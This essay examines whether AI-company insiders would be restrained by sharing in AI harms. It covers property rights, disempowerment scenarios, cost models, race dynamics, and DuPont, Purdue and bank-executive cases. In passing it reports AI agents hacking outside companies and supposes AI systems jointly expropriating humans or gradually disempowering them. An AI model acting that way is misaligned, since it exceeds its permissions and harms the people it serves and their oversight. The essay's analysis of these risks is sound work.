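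In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi makes the best argument that property would survive. Alaska's total wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because owners everywhere would fear being next. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation and took crops from peasants. The economy collapsed, and within a few years Lenin gave up on abolishing property.

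Assadi wants governments to give AI systems property rights, because systems that owned property would have the same reason to leave human property alone. He accepts that this would not restrain a single AI that overtook everyone else, because it would not need to consider other owners.

Such a sudden leap could happen if each doubling of total research effort more than doubled the efficiency of AI software, because AIs doing the research could then keep speeding up their own improvement. In January 2026 Assadi put the chance of this at 5–10%. METR's later estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress makes such a low figure harder to defend.

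Mowshowitz also objects that AI systems could respect one another's property and still agree to take people's. Governments and mobs have often robbed rich minorities that had little power while leaving other owners alone. Assadi replies that many kinds of AI would work alongside people in the same organisations, so "AI against humans" would not be an obvious way to divide the world. Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though it is far more sophisticated than he is.

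Groups that lost power have sometimes kept their property and sometimes had it taken. Some Indian royal families kept their lands under British rule until 1948. The Cherokee adopted the farming methods that Thomas Jefferson's government had encouraged and signed treaties with the United States, but Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway. Assadi argues that taking the land hurt the United States because other tribes became less willing to trust its offers, but this did little to help the Cherokee.

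In a comment on Lermen's essay, Alexander suggests that property could also survive because AI may keep following its developer's written rules, which would probably include obeying the law. Officials and company leaders are rich and would have little reason to abolish money, and no one else would have time to. Another commenter replies that executives, not ordinary shareholders, would decide what those rules were. A former insider's property could therefore depend on people still at the company she left.

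### What $50 million would buy

Suppose a researcher has left an AI company with $50 million after tax. Each of Anthropic's founders held about 380 times as much in late November 2026, but she could spend $1.5 million a year, which is only 3% of her money.

Under **relative disempowerment**, people stay well off but lose influence, and her money would keep her comfortable. If the economy grew a hundredfold and her investments kept pace, she would have $5 billion. If they only kept up with consumer prices, she would still have $50 million in today's money, which would pay for good food, doctors, travel and probably treatments that don't exist yet.

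The difference would matter for things no one can make more of. In one ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, everyone has enough, but Manhattan penthouses become even less affordable for the average person. If a $20 million penthouse rose in price with the economy, it would cost $2 billion, so she could buy it with $5 billion but not with $50 million.

She could not buy back the influence she had at work in either case. She would no longer know what the company was training or be able to object in a meeting. She could pay for political campaigns or a newspaper, but richer people could outspend her. In the same *AI 2027* ending, even the richest tycoons rank below the few people who control the AI. Leaving would have worked if her aim was to keep a safe and pleasant life, but if she cared about where society was going, she would have lost much of what mattered to her.

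Under **absolute disempowerment**, people can no longer secure basic needs, and her money would mainly delay that outcome. Suppose her family's food, energy and housing cost $50,000 a year. AI-run businesses then bid for the same land and energy, pushing these prices up by 25% a year, while her investments earn 5%. If she spent money on nothing else, her $50 million would last about 30 years. A similar family with $500,000 would run out in about six years, so having a hundred times as much money would let her family last only about five times as long.

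She would do much better if she owned the land, the energy supply or the businesses outbidding everyone, because her income might then rise with prices. Farmland would be a good investment, but governments can tax land easily because its owner can't move it abroad. This is one reason Trammell and Patel favour taxing it more than other capital. If the tax depended on what a data centre would pay for her fields, she might have to sell them.

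Money also helps only while someone is selling what she needs. Kulveit and colleagues warn that markets could stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on, because AI-focused work would be more profitable. An antibiotics factory needs chemicals, spare parts and many customers. A few thousand rich families might not be enough to keep it going, unless AI had made small batches of medicine cheap to produce. She might be unable to buy antibiotics reliably even if entertainment were almost free.

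*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that, at worst, political and company leaders could wait in bunkers while their AI systems competed, then take control of what those systems had gained. A researcher with $50 million could probably afford a bunker. But the rest of the plan requires AI that stays loyal for years without supervision, and she couldn't be sure of buying that.

**Expropriation by a state.** A state that took 90% of her wealth would leave her with $5 million, enough for most people to live on comfortably. A government that only wanted to support the poor would probably not need to take that much. If the economy were a hundred times larger, a tax of 1% of output would raise as much as the entire economy produces today.

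Governments might want more than that for political reasons. Trammell and Patel favour high taxes on large fortunes partly to keep economic power widely spread. They expect redistribution to become easier, as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to reward people for working hard. This also weakens the lesson of the Bolshevik example, because Russia's economy depended on people who could stop working or investing when the state took their property. A state that owned enough robots could take human fortunes without the same collapse, unless its AI systems also owned property and feared losing it.

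Her $50 million would be no use to her if the state took all of it, but before that she could spend it on citizenship elsewhere, investments in several countries and good lawyers. Moving capital might also become easier if returns rise. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, who puts all her new investment in the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5% a year, she needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in the other country. If it earns 100%, she needs no more than a year. But the owner has to move too, because a government that can arrest her can probably make her hand over a foreign account.

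No one has shown that AI would make governments seize private fortunes. When US officials restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, they didn't take anyone's shares. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) also points out that every developed country supports many people who do little paid work, particularly the elderly. Such arrangements might continue after AI replaced most workers. A retired insider would then be like a much richer pensioner, still depending on other people to honour her claims.

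Trammell and Ho also consider a stronger protection, in which citizens own machines that they can shut down or destroy. This "kill switch" would work a little like a strike. They admit that it might sound cartoonish and would be very risky if done badly, but they use it to illustrate what direct control over capital could mean. Ordinary shares don't give their owners that control. A small shareholder can sell or vote, but neither would stop a government that had decided to ignore her.

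### Harm that reaches everyone

Leaving with money works best in relative disempowerment, for someone who wants comfort more than influence. In absolute disempowerment, the money could protect her for decades, or longer if she owned the right assets. It gives little protection from a government determined to take everything, unless she has already moved herself and her money abroad.

Money could also stop mattering without anyone being harmed. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander imagines very capable AI that treats people kindly and gradually evens out their wealth. An insider who had kept her shares would then be no worse off than one who had sold. Alexander is not optimistic about this, because developers would have to let AI act on its own moral judgment.

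If AI caused a pandemic that no one could survive, a former researcher who had sold her shares would die along with the colleagues who had stayed, however she had spent her $50 million. A bunker might delay her death, or save her from a less severe disaster. But by leaving the company, she would have given up her best chance of preventing either disaster.

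## Does a personal cost that comes late still deter?

The prospect of dying in a disaster might change what a researcher does while she still works at an AI company. Shared fate can restrain developers through foresight, when they predict the harm and change course before it happens, or through feedback, when they change course because it has already hurt them.

If developers suffer only after it is too late to intervene, they can't learn from the harm in time to change course. But foreseeing the harm can still deter them, even if it is a long way off. For example, a 30-year-old may pay into a pension because she fears being poor decades later.

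### Foresight and feedback in 2026

OpenAI paused training after its agents hacked into outside companies in July, which is an example of feedback. Anthropic's decision in November looks more like foresight. The company delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic acted "proactively".

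Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. So the delay shows that a developer will accept a modest setback to avoid a harm it predicts, but not that it would accept a much larger one. It is also weak evidence for the shared-fate argument, since Amodei's stated reason was a higher standard of safety, not fear for his own life.

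Customers and courts mostly respond after an AI system has failed. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that customers could learn how safe a system is by watching it fail, but that this is dangerous if a failure could be irreversible. In a lawsuit, a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so a disaster costing a hundred times its assets may worry its shareholders no more than one just large enough to bankrupt it. If AI improves very suddenly, Askell and colleagues expect rules set in advance to work better than lost sales or lawsuits afterwards.

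Under gradual disempowerment, early feedback might even encourage developers to continue. Their sales and share prices would probably rise as companies replaced workers with AI, so an executive who judged by her own experience would believe for years that all was well.

### When would an insider stop?

A simple condition helps to show how much foresight could achieve. An insider who cares only about herself would continue if

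G > p × d × (1 − s) × L

where

- **G** is what she gains by continuing, such as pay and shares she would otherwise give up;
- **p** is how much her continuing adds to the probability of harm;
- **d** is the discount for delay, which is 1 if the harm comes immediately and smaller if it comes later;
- **s** is the share of her loss that exit cancels; and
- **L** is the loss she would suffer if the harm came and she had no way out.

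As an illustration, suppose she gains $10 million by continuing, would consider the harm as bad as losing $200 million, and discounts that harm by 5% for each year of delay. The $10 million is close to the average that sellers received in OpenAI's October 2025 share sale.

| Added probability of harm | Delay | Share of loss that exit cancels | Expected cost | Does she continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
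| 10% | 2 years | None | $18.1 million | No |
| 10% | 20 years | None | $7.5 million | Yes |
| 10% | 2 years | Half | $9.1 million | Yes |
| 1% | 2 years | None | $1.8 million | Yes |

In the top row, for example, the expected cost is 0.10 × 0.907 × 1 × $200 million. This is more than the $10 million she would gain, so she stops.

If exit cancels none of the cost and she adds 10% to the probability, a delay changes her decision only if it exceeds about 14 years. Harm in 2035, nine years away, would still cost her about $13 million in expectation. So if the forecasts of fast AI progress are roughly right, delay matters less than exit or the size of her own contribution. A two-year delay reduces the expected cost by only 9%, while exit could cut it by half and being one of many contributors could cut it by 90% or more.

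The discount rate matters more the longer the delay. Someone who discounted at 15% a year would put the expected cost of harm at about $15 million if it came in two years, but only $1.2 million if it came in 20. Delay also gives her more time to sell her shares and prepare. If these steps halved a loss 20 years away, even the more patient insider would face an expected cost of only $3.8 million.

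Selfish insiders with foresight should hold back much more if they fear extinction than if they fear relative disempowerment, because money protects comfort much better than it protects life.

The loss of $200 million is plausible for a rich person who fears for her life. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses a standard estimate of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American. Economists derive such figures from how much people will pay to avoid small risks of death, and richer people will pay more. By Jones's formulas, someone who spends $400,000 a year, ten times the average, would value another 40 years at about $130 million if each doubling of her spending were worth the same to her. If the value of extra spending fell faster than that, the figure could be over $1 billion.

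The prospect of losing power later may restrain founders less than their influence and wealth suggest. They influence their companies more than any employee does, and another $10 million would make no noticeable difference to someone with $19 billion. But money is probably not what keeps most of them working. A founder may want to win, stay in charge or cure a disease, and any of these could be worth far more to her than $10 million.

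The condition also assumes that she decides once and sticks to her decision, but people often put off unpleasant things. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes someone who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. A constant discount rate could explain the swimmer's hesitation only if it were something like 50% a minute. Bostrom uses the example to explain how a pause in AI development could go on forever, with people saying "not today" each time the launch date arrived. An executive could put off stopping in the same way, by deciding each time that the dangerous model was the one after next.

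### One person's share of the danger

In the table, the insider's expected loss falls most when she adds only 1% to the probability of harm. Even 1% is a lot for one employee at a company with thousands of staff. Katja Grace explores this problem in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), arguing that knowing AI could end humanity would not reliably stop people from using it, even if they cared unusually strongly about the future.

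One of her examples is a client who can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. The client believes that the AI lawyer has bad motives and that people are gradually disempowering humanity by giving such systems more resources. But one legal case makes almost no difference to this, and choosing the AI saves $9,900. The example illustrates gradual disempowerment well, because millions of customers could each make the same reasonable choice and regret the combined result.

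Another example is a person who can either release the largest AI model so far or try to call off the project. She thinks that models become a threat to humanity at some size, but sees only a 1% chance that this one is large enough. Calling it off would badly damage her career, so it would be worthwhile to her only if she valued humanity's future more than 100 times as much as what she would lose by stopping. She might release the next model for the same reason. If people released 20 such models, each with an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the total chance would be about 18%.

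Even a little concern for others could restrain an employee far more than fear for herself, because most of the expected harm falls on other people. Suppose her work makes it 0.01% more likely that AI kills everyone in two years. If her own loss would be $200 million, her expected cost is about $18,000, which a small bonus would outweigh. But in a world of 8 billion people, her work also causes 800,000 deaths on average. If she valued each stranger's life at even $100, that would add $80 million to the cost.

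Grace doubts that concern for others will be enough, because people usually care much less about future strangers than about immediate benefits to themselves. They rarely give away large amounts of money, even to people who need it more. She also expected that in many scenarios the catastrophe would come decades after the decisions that caused it. Forecasts have become shorter since 2022, which weakens this part of her argument. The rest doesn't depend on delay, since a client would have little selfish reason to pay the human lawyer even if the harm were due next year.

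### Companies that would all rather slow down

A company has more influence than one employee, but it may still add little to the danger if its competitors would do the same anyway. Suppose the company's model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a rival will release an equally dangerous one three months later. Holding back might reduce the total risk by only 1 percentage point. The company's directors would then face much the same calculation as the employee who adds 1%.

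Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe this as a collective action problem. All the companies would be better off if they cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. If one company spends less on safety so that it can move faster, its rivals become less likely to win, so they cut their spending too. The companies end up in roughly the same positions in the race, but all their models are more dangerous.

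In their account, companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another and expect large benefits from being careful together. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful alone and gains little by cheating, and if all of them would suffer badly when nobody is careful. Shared fate contributes mainly to this last condition, so it may not be enough on its own.

Amodei says that Anthropic tries to reduce the disadvantage of being the only careful company. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but accepts that commercial competition pushes companies the other way.

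Shared fate could still be enough to deter developers if the danger were high and immediate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, uses a simple model of two competitors to argue that a high enough risk of catastrophe makes the race a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if she is sure the other will join her.

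Suppose a company values winning at 10 units and would lose 90 units in a catastrophe. If its rival pauses and the chance of catastrophe is 5%, racing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90, or 5 units, so the company races. If the chance is 20%, racing is worth −10 units, so it would rather pause too. The threshold is 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. Above that, neither company needs the threat of punishment to keep an agreement to pause, but each must be sure that the other is keeping it, because a company that paused alone would face the same risk of catastrophe and also lose the race.

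In this model, the catastrophe arrives as soon as someone wins, and no one can escape any of it. Gradual disempowerment changes both assumptions. If the winner collected its benefits at once but the catastrophe came 20 years later, a discount rate of 5% would raise the dividing line from 10% to about 23%. If the catastrophe came immediately but developers could escape half of the harm, the line would be about 18%. With both changes, it would be about 37%. Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of disaster could therefore justify a joint pause if the disaster were sudden, but not if it were slow and he could escape half of it.

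The starting ratio of 90 to 10 is a guess, and someone who cared about other people would probably choose a higher one. But the calculation shows that a late cost weakens each company's own restraint and can also lead each company to break an agreement to stop together that it would otherwise gladly keep.

Players in a stag hunt are more likely to cooperate if everyone knows that everyone else wants to. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing Pacing the Frontier (2026), a petition by employees of AI companies. He hoped it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown of AI development. Signers give up little, however, so a signature is weaker evidence of willingness to cooperate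 than a company's decision to stop.

Agreements hold best when companies face the same choice repeatedly, but Askell and colleagues point out that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single choice. So if the timeline is short, the personal cost is more immediate, but companies have fewer chances to learn that they can trust each other.

Some industries have cooperated on safety. US nuclear power companies have an organisation that inspects plants and shares good practice. It has a better reputation than the chemical industry's voluntary scheme, possibly because a government regulator can punish nuclear companies that fall short.

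### A longer life as a reason to hurry

So far, the gain from continuing has been money or winning. Insiders might also hope that AI will cure the diseases that would otherwise kill them. This gives someone who is afraid of dying a reason to speed up.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks what risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If each doubling of a person's spending is worth about the same to her, she should accept a risk of up to roughly one in three. If the value of extra money falls faster than that, as many economists assume, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% or 1.9%, depending on how much faster.

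The 4.9% figure is low because the person already has most of what money can give her. In that version of the model, her quality of life is worth 6 units a year today and could never exceed 7, even with infinite wealth, so it would make little sense to risk 6 units for the chance of at most one more. This should make rich insiders especially cautious, and Jones notes that rich people should be less willing than poor people to take such gambles. In slides on the same research, Jones (2025) wonders whether entrepreneurs are simply "not very risk averse".

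If AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29.0%, and from 1.9% to 26.5%. Most of this rise occurs because people would discount the future less. In Jones's model, people value each year 1% less than the one before because they are impatient, and another 1% less because they might die first. Halving the death rate reduces the total discount from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. Someone could then accept a 25% chance of losing that future and be no worse off than before.

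Bostrom reaches a much higher number. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a heart condition that would otherwise kill the patient. Suppose people have 40 years left on average. If AI cured ageing and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Building it would increase their life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is slightly more than 40 years.

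The 97% figure comes from a simple calculation that leaves out future generations, compares building AI immediately with never building it, and gives a year in the distant future the same weight as next year. Bostrom doesn't recommend taking that risk. If people discounted future years at 5%, as the insider in the table does, his method would put the break-even risk at about 32%, because discounting makes extra centuries of life less attractive, just as it makes a late catastrophe less frightening.

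Insiders can also wait for AI to become safer. Suppose the risk is 20% now and safety research reduces it by a fifth every year. By Bostrom's formula, without discounting, someone with 40 years left to live would do best to wait about three years for AI. Someone with 60 years left should wait about five, and someone with only 10 should not wait at all. A young engineer and an elderly investor who agree about the danger and both want to survive could therefore want AI at different times.

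People don't always follow this logic. It implies that the mathematician Olle Häggström, who was 58 when he replied to Bostrom, should have less reason to wait than a younger person. But in *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for accelerating AI under present circumstances "abhorrent". In many of Bostrom's own models, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. Safety research would achieve the most during that pause.

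*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that people who care about their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than humanity as a whole, because an individual will probably die within decades if nothing changes, while humanity could survive much longer. Binder adds that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the risk of extinction. This is a serious problem for the shared-fate argument, because the fear of death that is supposed to restrain developers could instead persuade them to continue.

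However, one company's contribution to longer lives may be as small as its contribution to the danger. If a rival would have cured cancer three months later, an executive gains only those three months by racing. They could matter a great deal if she is dying of cancer, but hardly at all if she is healthy. Most insiders therefore have a stronger personal interest in someone building AI soon than in their own company building it first.

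Self-interest can also support spending on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the US economy produces per person in a year. In most of his scenarios, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. But a developer that paid for safety research would receive only a small share of the benefit, because the research would protect everyone.

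Both Jones and Bostrom assume that AI either kills everyone at once or makes life much better. Under gradual disempowerment, people might instead get the new medicines in the 2030s and lose their influence slowly, with any threat to their basic needs coming later still. An insider who mainly wanted to live longer would then benefit before she was harmed, which would make her harder to restrain than in either model.

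### Do insiders believe their own warnings?

All these calculations assume that insiders act on the probabilities they state. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this. They accept that incentives explain part of what AI companies do, but they call this kind of explanation "somewhat overdoing things" and think disbelief, optimism and familiarity with extreme risks explain more.

Disbelief lowers the probability an insider acts on. Suppose she tells an interviewer that her work adds 10% to the chance of disaster, but makes decisions as if it added 0.5%. Her expected cost from harm two years away then falls from $18.1 million to less than $1 million, so she would continue even if she had no competitors and couldn't sell her shares.

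The way people in the industry discuss risk gives this explanation some support. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, engineers generally design bridges to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over 50 years. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", a level of risk he would presumably not accept when driving across a bridge.

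People can get used to risks they could easily reduce. For more than two decades after the 1950s, between 1 and 10 in every 10,000 patients died from anaesthesia. Anaesthetists had apparently come to see this rate as normal, partly because it was low compared with other dangers of surgery. They later reduced it about a hundredfold with a simple set of monitoring standards. But the risk was to patients, so this is better evidence that professionals get used to risk than that they ignore danger to themselves.

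Who founded the companies may also matter. Yudkowsky and Soares say that almost everyone who later ran a leading AI company had already heard the arguments that superintelligence would be lethal. In their view, people who fully accepted those arguments didn't start AI companies, so the industry ended up with leaders who had convinced themselves that things would be fine. They add that some researchers now justify the race by saying that China would otherwise win, although people didn't give that reason when OpenAI began. It could be a later excuse or a response to China's progress since then.

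One way to tell disbelief from competitive pressure would be to see what developers did if their rivals credibly offered to stop. A developer who continued only because of competition would welcome the offer, but one who didn't really believe in the danger would refuse, because stopping would mean giving up a lot and wouldn't seem to make her any safer.

Amodei wants to slow down and would like the US to coordinate with China on safety, but he considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks AI has great benefits and that developers can make it safely, so he might refuse a complete stop even if everyone else agreed to it. He is optimistic about what developers can achieve, but that doesn't mean he secretly thinks there is no danger. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably see that optimism as the problem.

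Their account of what insiders privately feel is a guess, and it may fit some people much better than others. Even if it is right, incentives may also play a part. An executive who earns a fortune from AI has a reason to doubt the danger, and that doubt makes giving up the money seem pointless.

If disbelief is the main problem, a frightening experience like OpenAI's security breach in July might restrain developers more than a better argument would. Without such an experience, a delay could make foreseeing the harm less of a deterrent in two ways. Discounting at 5% a year reduces a $20 million expected cost to $7.5 million if the harm is 20 years away. If harm that distant also feels half as likely as it is, the perceived cost falls to $3.8 million.

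## What happened in industries where harm reached decision-makers late?

In 1984 managers at the American chemical company DuPont decided to keep releasing a toxic chemical near a factory in West Virginia. DuPont made its largest payment for the harm 33 years later, when most of the people who had run the company in 1984 had retired or died.

No industry has been through gradual disempowerment, but chemicals, painkillers and banking provide some evidence of how people behave when the harm from their decisions is likely to reach them late. In all three, the harm was to decision-makers' money, reputations or companies, not their lives, so the cases are more useful for judging the effects of delay and exit than how people respond to a danger that could kill them.

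### DuPont and C8

DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make the non-stick coating Teflon. Shapira and Zingales reconstructed the company's decisions from thousands of internal documents that came out in court (*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, 2026). By the end of the 1970s, DuPont knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. In 1981, after a study found birth defects in rats, it checked the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA while pregnant. Two had eye and nostril defects. The company moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the neighbours. In 1984, employees quietly collected tap water around the plant, including from their own homes, and found PFOA in it.

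The heads of nine business units met that May to choose between three options. The table gives Shapira and Zingales's estimates of the costs in 1984 dollars.

| Option | Cost to DuPont | Harm to people nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using C8 | About $1.1 billion in lost profits | No new pollution |
| Keep using C8 and build an incinerator | $18.8 million | Much less |
| Keep using C8 and do nothing | About $100 million, if the pollution came to light | At least $369 million |

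DuPont's business heads understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they chose to do nothing, and the company then more than doubled production. The incinerator would have cost about a twentieth as much as the harm, even on a deliberately low estimate that covers only six diseases among 70,000 people and leaves out environmental damage.

By 2017 DuPont had agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion in fines, settlements and medical monitoring. A manager in 1984 could have earned 9.8% a year on safe government bills. Discounted at that rate, the $670 million that DuPont paid in 2017 was worth about $31 million in 1984, and all the payments together were worth about $100 million. So a manager who cared only about shareholders' money would have spent $18.8 million on the incinerator only if she thought the chance of having to pay was above about 19%.

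Shapira and Zingales doubt that anyone at DuPont thought the chance was that high, because the company paid so much only after four pieces of luck:

- A farming family whose cattle had died found, through a relative, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. He noticed a single mention of C8 in tens of thousands of documents.
- One of DuPont's own lawyers had written frank emails without realising that a court could obtain them.
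- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
- The residents' lawyers spent settlement money on a study of about 65,000 people, which linked C8 to the six diseases.

If each of these four events had an independent 50% chance of happening, the chance of all four was about 6%. The chance of a large payment was probably higher, because a journalist, a doctor or another lawyer might have exposed DuPont in some other way.

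A chemical company manager in 1984 could reasonably have expected to keep a risk secret. Better evidence of this comes from 1991, when the US environmental regulator briefly offered reduced penalties to companies that admitted risks they should already have reported. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

The 19% also depends on the high interest rates of the time. At 5% a year, the same payments would have been worth about $300 million in 1984, and doing nothing would have paid only if the chance of having to pay was below about 6%. (Lower rates would also have raised the present cost of running an incinerator for decades, which pushes the figure back up a little.)

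Delay protected individuals even more than it protected the company. By the time the press took a serious interest in 2003, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired, and the coverage didn't connect the other ten with C8. Of the executives who appear in the internal documents, the press named only the chief medical officer, whose department had lost the argument. Chad Holliday, a later chief executive, published a book on sustainable business while running DuPont and went on to chair Bank of America.

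None of this proves that the managers worked out the odds and decided to poison people for profit. The memo of the 1984 meeting left out important findings and recorded a consensus that low exposure to C8 was not a health hazard, and some of those present may have believed it. But when DuPont's scientists asked for money in 1991 to study the effects of exposure, executives eventually decided to "do the study after we are sued". The prospect of a lawsuit might have made the company more careful, but instead it led the company to put off research into the harm.

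DuPont was much more careful with its own workers than with its neighbours. It set strict limits on workers' exposure and acted within months when workers' babies seemed to be at risk. This gives the shared-fate argument some support, though DuPont may have been more careful because it expected workers to find out and sue sooner than neighbours would.

The DuPont case's relevance to AI depends partly on the length of the delay. DuPont's largest payment came in 2017, late enough that discounting reduced it to less than a twentieth of its face value. The same interest rate would discount harm in 2035 by only a little over half.

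### Purdue Pharma

The Sackler family's company, Purdue Pharma, began selling OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, in 1996. WTOP's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers* (2026) reports that opioid overdoses have contributed to more than 900,000 deaths in the US since 1999. Prescription painkillers caused most of the early deaths, and heroin and fentanyl caused most of the later ones.

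At DuPont, the managers who made the decision mostly escaped because they were old or unknown. The Sacklers, who owned Purdue Pharma, were neither. According to *Supreme Court Decides Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P*, the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary of a 2024 ruling, the family recognised that the lawsuits would eventually affect them directly and began a "milking" programme. They paid themselves up to 70% of Purdue's revenue each year, about $11 billion in total. This reduced the company's assets by 75%, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2019.

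The family's behaviour is a warning about foresight. On this account, the Sacklers predicted a personal cost and responded by moving their money.

The Sacklers did not get to keep it all. A first settlement would have had them pay up to $6 billion and shielded them from civil lawsuits over opioids, but the Supreme Court blocked it 5–4 (Associated Press, 2024). A new $7.4 billion settlement took effect on May 1, 2026, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *$7.4 Billion Settlement With Purdue Pharma And Sackler Family Goes Into Effect* (2026). The Sacklers will pay at least $6.5 billion of this according to WTOP, and up to $6.5–7 billion according to *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring* by Davis Polk, Purdue's own lawyers. They also lost the company, and anyone who refuses a payment can still sue them.

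Whether the family came out ahead depends on what one counts. Mulvihill (2026) points out in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers* that nearly half of the money they withdrew went to taxes they paid on Purdue's behalf. That left them a little under $6 billion, less than they have agreed to pay back.

But the Sacklers have had years to invest the money and can take until about 2041 to finish paying. KTVU's *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma, Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect* lists payments of just over $1.5 billion in May 2026, $500 million in each of the next two years and $400 million in 2029. If the family paid the remaining $3.6 billion in equal yearly amounts and earned 5% a year on its money, the total of $6.5 billion would be equivalent to paying about $5.1 billion in 2026. A congressional committee estimated in 2021 that the family was worth $11 billion,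 so they will probably still be very rich after paying.

They will also stay out of prison. The federal judge who sentenced the company in April 2026 criticised prosecutors for not charging anyone and said that "those who started the epidemic will not serve a sentence", according to OPB's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (2026). She had sent drug dealers to prison for selling OxyContin.

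Still, the courts have gone further against the family than most rich people would expect. In October 2026, 30 years after OxyContin went on sale, former Purdue head Richard Sackler failed to stop the sale of his Connecticut mansion to help pay for the settlement. The judge did not rule out evicting him and his wife (Colliander, 2026, *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*).

Most AI insiders would be harder to pursue in this way. The Sacklers took cash out of Purdue, which left less for the people suing it. When a founder of Anthropic sells shares to other investors, the company's assets don't change, so people the company later harms would have no obvious grounds for reclaiming the money. A buyback like OpenAI's in August 2026 is closer to what the Sacklers did, because the cash comes from the company. But the $7 billion buyback was under 1% of OpenAI's valuation, and no one has suggested that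 it made OpenAI unable to pay its debts.

### Banks before 2008

When the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, many people believed that their leaders had lost almost everything too. Lehman's chief executive, Dick Fuld, supposedly lost $1 billion on shares he had never sold. If so, a huge personal stake did not make him careful, and critics of bankers' pay could hardly claim that he took risks because he could cash out first.

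In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann showed that this story was wrong by adding up what the top five executives at each bank had taken out since 2000. In January 2009 dollars, the ten executives received $491 million in cash bonuses and sold $1,966 million of shares, a combined average of about $246 million each (The Baseline Scenario, *The Myth of Dick Fuld*, 2009). In a newspaper article, *Bankers had cashed in before the music stopped* (2009), Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives also suffered significant losses, but by then the executives had already turned fortunes into cash.

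In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009) studied the chief executives of many banks and found no sign that they had reduced their shareholdings before or during the crisis, or bought protection against a fall in the share price. These executives lost enormous sums. Banks whose chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders did no better in the crisis, and there was some evidence that they did worse.

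Both findings can be true, because an executive who sells shares every year may still own just as many at the end. Suppose the head of a bank owns a million shares. Each year the bank gives him another 200,000 and he sells 200,000 at $50. After eight years he has received $80 million in cash and still owns a million shares. If the bank then fails, he loses $50 million but is still rich. Fahlenbrach and Stulz would observe that he never reduced his holding and suffered a huge loss, while Bebchuk and colleagues would observe that he had already taken out $80 million.

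A third study, Bhagat and Bolton (2011), suggests that many bank chiefs were in roughly this position. It covered the 14 largest US financial institutions between 2000 and 2008. *Another CEO scandal*, in Maclean's, reports that their chief executives were 30 times more likely to sell their own bank's shares than to buy them. Their combined earnings over the period exceeded their 2008 losses on those shares by $649 million.

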